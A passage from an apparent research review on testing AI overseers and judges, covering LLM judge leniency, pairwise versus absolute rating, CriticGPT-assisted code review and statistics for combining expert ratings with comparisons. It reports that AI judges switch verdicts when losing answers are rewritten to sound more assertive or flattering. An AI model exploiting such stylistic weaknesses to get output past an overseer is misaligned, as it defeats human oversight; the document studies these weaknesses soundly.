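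A pairwise test can show slight evidence of an overseer's leniency when ratings tie at the top of the scale. Suppose experts label four search results 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an overseer adds one point to each, up to a maximum of 3. Its ratings are 1, 2, 3 and 3. It orders five of the six pairs correctly and ties the last, so that tie is the only sign of leniency in the pairwise test. If a label of 2 or more counts as relevant, the overseer accepts three results, while the experts accept two.

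*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* measured leniency in four small open models, using human relevance labels from 0 to 3. The models also chose between two passages with different human labels. They judged each pair in both orders, and if the two choices contradicted each other, the pair counted as a tie. The results for the 2019 dataset were as follows.

| Model | Rated above the human label | Mean bias | Correct choices, leaving out ties | Correct choices, ties as errors |
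| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.8% | +0.74 | 89.5% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.7% | +0.56 | 84.7% | 57.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2% | +0.56 | 87.8% | 56.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47.0% | +0.46 | 92.7% | 50.6% |

The choice of reference doesn't always change the winner. Qwen did best on both absolute ratings and pairs when ties were left out. Gemma, the most lenient model, came second on those pairs, while Llama was less lenient and came last. But if ties on pairs count as errors, Llama comes first and Qwen drops to third.

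The models made the ratings and the choices separately, so the two sets of scores come from different judgments. In their ratings, the models often called non-relevant passages somewhat relevant but rarely gave them the top label. When the test used only two labels, relevant and non-relevant, Gemma accepted a passage that the human assessors had rejected in 38% of all cases, and rejected one they had accepted in only 4%.

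*JUDGEBERT* (2025) gives an example from law, where programs score how well a simplified sentence preserves the meaning of the original. BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity, had the second-highest correlation with human ratings, but it scored above the human rating in 82% of cases. *JUDGEBERT* argues that a program that scores too low is merely strict, while one that scores too high lets bad simplifications through. That holds only if a given score means the same thing from the program as from a human, which is hard to guarantee for a general similarity measure.

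Arabzadeh and Clarke know that AI judges tend to be lenient, and they score the order of documents partly to avoid this problem. Scoring order suits search, but not an overseer that has to approve single outputs.

### Does the overseer's format have to match?

An overseer can rate outputs or choose between them, whichever the experts do. Bansal and colleagues found that a reward model trained on comparisons came out ahead only when workers compared outputs, which suggests that it helps to match the overseer's format to the experts'. Two studies of AI judges appear to disagree about which format is better for the judge.

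In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant features influence AI judges. They first recorded which of two chatbot answers each judge preferred. Another AI model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its factual content, including any errors. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they chose between the two answers, but in only 9% when they rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. The pattern held for all four judges, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

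These percentages measure changes from the judge's own earlier verdict, not disagreement with experts. Some of the rewritten answers may have been clearer, which could justify a changed verdict.

A second experiment by Tripathi and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty. Each request included three formatting instructions, such as the number of paragraphs, and a program checked whether the answers followed them. The judges were told to consider only these instructions. When two answers followed all three and differed only in style, the judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons, but gave the answers equal ratings 85% to 93% of the time.

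The researchers also used a more assertive tone in answers that broke some of the instructions. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of the ratings stayed about the same. The accuracy results matter because stable verdicts alone are weak evidence of a good judge. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would never change its verdict, but couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

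*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) found an advantage for pairwise judging. Native speakers rated pairs of AI responses in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and tone. Eight AI models then rated the responses either one at a time or two at a time. Seeing both responses raised macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five grades, by up to 12.4 points. Agreement with the human raters on the win, loss or tie implied by each pair of ratings rose by up to 18 points. Even so, no model in this comparison reached a macro-F1 of 40% or matched the human verdict on more than 60% of pairs.

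The studies differ mainly in what they mean by "pairwise". Tripathi and colleagues' judges had to name the better answer or declare a tie. In Whitehouse and colleagues' study, the judges gave each response its own rating and never stated a preference, so the method was absolute rating with a second response in view.

The studies also measured different things. Tripathi and colleagues added features that should not have mattered and checked whether they changed the judge's verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses. If people favour an assertive tone, a judge that shares this bias would score lower in the first study but higher in the second.

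The human raters in *MENLO* also saw both responses before rating them. A response might get a 3 partly because the other one was much better, and a model shown only the first response couldn't take that into account. Some of the gain may therefore come from showing the AI judge what the human raters saw. Three graded examples from other tasks helped much less than the second response did. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because any second response might help a judge decide what a good answer looks like.

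Both results could hold for the same judge. Seeing a second answer may help it use the scale properly, while having to pick a winner may lead it to exaggerate a trivial difference. Researchers could test this by showing the same judges both answers and having them rate the answers in one condition and choose between them in the other. Song and colleagues ran this comparison with human translators, who agreed more when they marked errors side by side than when they only chose the better translation.

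An overseer can score well without using the same format as the experts. In Arabzadeh and Clarke's study, the AI judge that made pairwise choices matched the order of the human grades better than the judge that gave grades.

### Human and AI-assisted overseers

No published experiment seems to have scored the same human or AI-assisted overseers against both expert ratings and expert preferences. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* compared people's ratings of image captions with known scores. The average of eight people's ratings differed from the known scores by about half a point on a 5-point scale and had a rank correlation of 0.91 with them. Individual raters differed considerably, so a panel can look like a much better overseer than most of its members.

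The closest experiment with assisted overseers is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It compared reviews of AI-written code by people working alone, by an AI model called CriticGPT, and by people who started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit, delete or add to them. The people were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python.

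Contractors from the same pool then judged the reviews. They saw four reviews of the same code at once, without knowing who had written them, and rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it missed a severe problem and whether it reported a fake one. McAleese and colleagues turned the ratings into preferences for the higher-rated review, because people's ratings are more consistent within one comparison than across many.

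The study has both ratings and preferences, but they come from the same judgments. The overall rating was not really absolute, because the form asked how good each review was "relative to the others", and a 7 meant only that the review was the best of the four.

For code with bugs that a person had already found, the contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews over unaided people's 62.8% of the time, and the team's reviews over unaided people's 60.4% of the time. The 2.4-point difference could easily be chance.

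The separate questions were more useful. CriticGPT and the team both wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and the team was no more thorough than CriticGPT. But unaided people reported the fewest fake problems and trivial complaints, followed by the team and then CriticGPT. The best overseer therefore depends on whether missed bugs or false alarms are worse. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* accurately describes the team as more thorough than people alone and less prone to invented bugs than the model alone, but the two claims use different baselines.

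The contractors who rated the reviews agreed most about whether a review had caught a specific bug described to them. When they compared two reviews of ordinary low-rated code with no bug described, they often disagreed about which was better. Planting a known bug in the code made their preferences considerably more consistent.

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether AI critiques helped contractors pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem. One solution passed its tests and the other failed, and contractors had 20 minutes to choose without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the AI critic did not help significantly. So AI assistance looked valuable when contractors' judgments of the reviews were the reference, but not when test results were.

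This contrast is suggestive, but the second test was much harder. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find ones that passed, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique. Without both kinds of scoring on the same code, we can't tell how much of the change came from the reference and how much from the harder problems.

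## How should limited expert time be divided between ratings and comparisons?

When outputs take a long time to read, experts should usually rate every output they read and then compare the ones with similar ratings. Reading takes up most of the experts' time, so the comparisons add little, and one statistical model can combine both kinds of judgment. However, the evidence that a mixture works better than either format alone comes almost entirely from simulations, mostly about picking the best few items.

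### Counting judgments and information

Rating 20 outputs once each takes 20 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 190. Researchers can fit scores with far fewer comparisons. If each output appears in six pairs, experts make 60 comparisons, because each comparison covers two outputs.

A rating can also carry more information than a choice. One *bit* is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. A forced choice between two outputs therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a 7-point rating carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

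Noise reduces the information in both ratings and comparisons. If experts pick the better output nine times out of ten, each comparison carries about 0.53 bits. If ratings follow a bell curve and have a reliability of 0.5, each carries at most 0.5 bits about an output's quality. A noisy rating can therefore carry less information than a fairly accurate comparison. But comparisons only show which outputs are better than others, so no number of them can show whether an output is acceptable.

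### When comparisons beat ratings

Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested both formats in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven tasks with 100 crowd workers each. Workers either gave a number for each item or chose which of two items had the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices and counted errors. The tagline task had no correct answers, so they measured its error by how often workers disagreed.

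Workers who compared items made fewer errors and finished sooner on all seven tasks. But they apparently made only half as many judgments, since the items came in pairs. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reuses the data, and its response counts support this. The table shows the median time for each task divided by the number of judgments.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, giving numbers | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per number |
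| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 11 | 19 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 36 | 66 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 6 | 7 |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 50 | 34 |

On taglines, the task most like judging AI outputs, comparing was barely more consistent and took longer per judgment.

Shah and colleagues also worked out when comparisons give better estimates of quality than ratings. Suppose experts make n judgments of d outputs. Let σc² be the variance of the noise in a rating, and σo² the variance of the noise in the difference an expert perceives between two outputs. The average squared error per output is dσc²/n for ratings and some multiple of dσo²/n for comparisons. Both errors are proportional to d/n, so the number of outputs and judgments doesn't affect which format is more accurate. Comparisons are more accurate if their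 noise is low enough relative to that of ratings.

The theorem gives only loose bounds on how low that is. Comparisons are certain to be better only if σo is less than about a ninth of σc, and ratings only if σo is more than about 70 times σc. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) extended the result to a wider class of models that includes Bradley–Terry, but they did not find the exact threshold either.

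For many outputs of similar quality, comparisons estimate the difference between two outputs more accurately than the same number of ratings if the noise variance of a comparison, σo², is less than about 1.27 times that of a rating, σc². This follows from a standard variance calculation. With n judgments of d outputs, the squared error in the estimated difference is 2dσc²/n for ratings and about (π/2)dσo²/n for comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

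Suppose random error adds a variance of 0.5 to ratings, differences in experts' generosity add another 0.5, and experts compare two outputs by rating each in their heads. An expert's generosity cancels out of the comparison, leaving the random errors of the two ratings, so the comparison's noise variance, σo², is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If different experts rate different outputs, the noise variance of ratings, σc², is also 1, and comparisons are slightly better. If researchers can subtract each expert's generosity, σc² falls to 0.5 and ratings are better. Comparisons would then be better only if seeing two outputs together reduced σo² by more than a third.

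Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in a small pilot on tasks with known answers. For open-ended work, researchers could use outputs with planted flaws, although experts may be more consistent about those than about ordinary differences in quality.

### How many judgments a small difference needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of comparisons needed to detect that one system is better than another. If experts prefer the better system with probability 0.5 + δ, a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about

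n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ².

For a system that wins 55% of comparisons, δ is 0.05 and n is about 1,050. Halving δ quadruples the number.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 42 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 55% | 1,050 |
| 52% | 6,600 |

These figures leave out ties. If experts call a fifth of pairs equal, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,310 comparisons. At an hour per comparison, roughly the pace in GDPval, one person would need 33 weeks of full-time work.

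Having experts rate both outputs for each task could reduce the number of tasks needed, because ratings show the size of each difference as well as its direction. About 665 tasks are enough if the differences between ratings follow a bell curve and are no noisier than the comparisons.

The formula also applies to two overseers tested on the same pairs, but only the pairs that exactly one of them gets right help show which is better. Suppose 20% of pairs are like this, and the better overseer is right on 60% of them, so its overall accuracy is four percentage points higher. Detecting that difference takes 263 of these pairs, or about 1,300 pairs in total.

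Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons, with the example of a system that wins 56% of 50 comparisons. But that result has a margin of error of 14 points, so the true win rate could be from 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter and plan the study to detect it. Lee is right that failing to find a difference with too few judgments doesn't show that two systems are equal.

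Repeated judgments of the same pair add less information than judgments of new pairs. If three experts judge each pair and their verdicts correlate at 0.3, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of 1.6, from 1,050 to 1,680. Researchers ranking systems should therefore spread experts over more tasks. Testing an overseer on single outputs still requires several judgments of each pair, because one expert's mistake could otherwise count against the overseer.

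### When reading takes most of the time

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* cites an experiment on paintings in which comparing took 60% less time than rating. People can take in two paintings at a glance, so much of the time goes into the judgment. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Benefits of Diversity* that with long reports, most of the effort goes into studying the material. Once an expert has studied a report, she can rate it or compare it with another she has already studied with little extra effort.

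Suppose a report takes 20 minutes to read, and any judgment takes one more minute.

| Plan for 20 reports | Expert time |
| --- | --- |
| 20 ratings | 7 hours |
| 60 comparisons, reading both reports each time | 41 hours |
| 20 ratings and 60 comparisons, reading each report once | 8 hours |

The last plan is optimistic, because nobody can keep 20 reports in mind. A more realistic plan is for the expert to read four reports in one sitting, rate each one and compare all six pairs. Five sittings give 20 ratings and 30 comparisons in 7.5 hours. The expert would never compare reports from different sittings, so the comparisons alone wouldn't be enough to rank reports across the five groups. The ratings would be enough if the expert uses the scale the same way each time.

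The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study ranked three long reports at a time and could have added overall ratings in little extra time.

### Fitting one set of scores

A combined design has three steps:

1. An expert reads each output and rates it on a scale with a defined pass mark.
2. She compares selected pairs, mainly those with similar ratings.
3. Researchers find the scores that make all the ratings and choices most probable.

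If rᵢ is output i's rating, sᵢ is its score and σ is the typical error in a rating, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

−Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)²/(2σ²) + Σ wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j).

The first sum penalises scores that are far from the ratings. The second is the Bradley–Terry likelihood, where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. The scores are in rating points, and an output that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of the time. Researchers would normally estimate this relationship between score gap and win rate, as well as σ, from the data.

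Suppose an expert gives A and B a rating of 5 and C a rating of 3. In repeated comparisons, A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C all four times. The table shows the best-fitting scores for two values of σ.

| Output | Rating | Score if σ = 1 | Score if σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5.46 | 5.19 |
| B | 5 | 4.91 | 4.93 |
| C | 3 | 2.63 | 2.89 |

The comparisons separate A from B, which the ratings left tied. The ratings keep the gap between B and C finite, which it wouldn't be with comparisons alone. The ratings also set the overall level of the scores, which comparisons can't do, so the average score stays at 4.33, the average rating. A lower σ gives the ratings more weight, so the scores stay closer to them.

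Fitted scores can also be misleading near the pass mark. If the pass mark in the example is 5, B now fails, although the expert gave it a passing rating and said only that A was better. Researchers should get more ratings of such borderline outputs instead of relying on the fitted score.

Fageot and colleagues use a more general version in which a rating is a comparison between the output and a hidden threshold. The model learns this threshold from the data, so it serves as an anchor that nobody has to write. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) links the two kinds of judgment with a linear equation, rating = a × score + b, and sets the score of undistorted reference images to zero.

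*LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), on video quality, adds a term for each rater's generosity. This helps when raters differ, but the ratings again no longer determine the overall level of the scores. If every rater's generosity goes up by one point and every score goes down by one, the predicted ratings stay the same. To fix the level, researchers have to assume that the average rater is neither strict nor generous, or include some outputs of known quality.

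### Choosing the pairs

*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) has people rate images first and then uses comparisons only for pairs that the ratings left ambiguous. This saves time, but the comparisons can't correct the order of two images that the ratings ranked wrongly. Including some pairs with ratings one point apart would help catch such errors.

The pairs also need to connect the outputs well. If 20 outputs form two groups of ten and experts make only one comparison across the groups, the estimated gap between the groups depends on that one judgment, however many comparisons experts make within each group. Shah and colleagues show that a well-mixed design in which each output appears in only a few pairs can have an error that grows with the number of outputs no faster than if experts compared every pair.

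Two simulation studies tested whether mixing ratings and comparisons improves accuracy. Fageot and colleagues found no gain when the two took equal time and the pairs were random. Mixing did improve accuracy when comparisons took longer than ratings, errors on the best items counted most, and early ratings guided the choice of pairs. In the most striking case, the accuracy measure rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. But that case had 100 items and enough time for 1,000 ratings per item, far beyond any expert study.

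*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) used a more realistic budget of four ratings per item. Ratings were thumbs up or down and were correct 75% of the time, while comparisons were correct 85% of the time. The method chose each new judgment based on the results so far. It used the first half of the budget mostly on ratings, then moved to comparisons between items near the cutoff.

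With ratings alone, the chosen items fell short of the best ones in value by 1.3 to 16 times as much as with the mixture of ratings and comparisons. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison took as long as two ratings. When it took as long as three, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture.

This probably understates the value of ratings for testing overseers. Choosing the best few items requires only their order, so Goldberger and Rudi designed their method to place no value on learning the items' average quality. But a test of whether an overseer accepts bad work depends on that average. The comparisons in such a test should also focus on outputs near the pass mark rather than those near the top.

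Close pairs are hard, so researchers who want to measure an overseer's typical accuracy on pairs should also have experts compare some randomly chosen pairs.

### Using safety ratings to reverse preferences

Elhassan and colleagues combined the two formats differently in their ranking of medical AI models on MOOVE. They reversed a clinician's preference if the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. They then refitted the Bradley–Terry model and report that the order of the AI models changed materially.

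The reversal prevents a model from gaining credit for answers that the same clinician rated as less safe or less accurate. Such contradictions are rare, so the rule would reverse at most about 6% of preferences in the comparisons with complete data. Even so few reversals can change the order of models with similar win rates. For example, a model that wins 52% of its comparisons would drop to 47% if reversals turned 5% of all its comparisons from wins into losses.

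The rule does nothing about pairs in which both answers are equally dangerous, so the top model could still be unsafe.

The main objection to the rule is that it treats the rating as correct whenever a rating and a preference conflict, though either could be wrong. Suppose preferences are right about which answer is safer 84% of the time and ratings are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they conflict, the rating is right only 43% of the time, so reversing the preference makes the data worse. Elhassan and colleagues report that clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness, which makes reversals based on accuracy especially doubtful.

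The word "or" in the paper's rule also creates a problem. Suppose a clinician prefers an answer rated +2 for harmlessness and +1 for accuracy to one rated −2 for harmlessness and +2 for accuracy. The rejected answer is dangerous, but the rule as written would count it as the winner because it scored higher on accuracy. A better rule would reverse a preference only when the chosen answer is a clear safety failure and the other is not. Researchers could also use the combined likelihood, which weighs each judgment by its reliability, and report the share of dangerous answers separately.

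### Are the two judgments independent?

The combined likelihood treats ratings and comparisons as independent evidence. If an expert misreads a report, she may rate it too low and then prefer the other report for the same reason. The model would count that mistake twice and give scores that look more certain than they are. Scores would also look too certain if she adjusted one judgment to fit the other, as may have happened on MOOVE.

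To test how much doing both tasks in one sitting affects the results, researchers could randomly assign experts to rate and compare the same outputs either in one sitting or a week apart. Half of each group would compare first. A third group would make the same comparisons twice, a week apart, to measure how often experts change their minds between sessions.

Suppose experts' comparisons contradict their ratings in 4% of pairs when they do both in one sitting, and in 12% when they do them a week apart. If the group that repeats its comparisons also reverses 12% of its choices, switching formats probably adds little disagreement, and the 4% mostly reflects experts using the same reading for both tasks or wanting to be consistent. If that group reverses only 5%, rating and comparing probably lead people to different verdicts. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling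 Assumptions* provides a test of whether direct comparisons and choices derived from ratings follow the same distribution, which could help to analyse the results.

Separate sessions take more expert time because experts have to read everything again. Detecting a rise in contradictions from 4% to 8% would take about 740 pairs in each group, and if each report takes 20 minutes to read, the second reading alone could take nearly 500 hours. Detecting a rise from 4% to 15% would take only about 145 pairs per group. Researchers could use short outputs to look for a smaller effect, but experts may remember short outputs differently from long reports.
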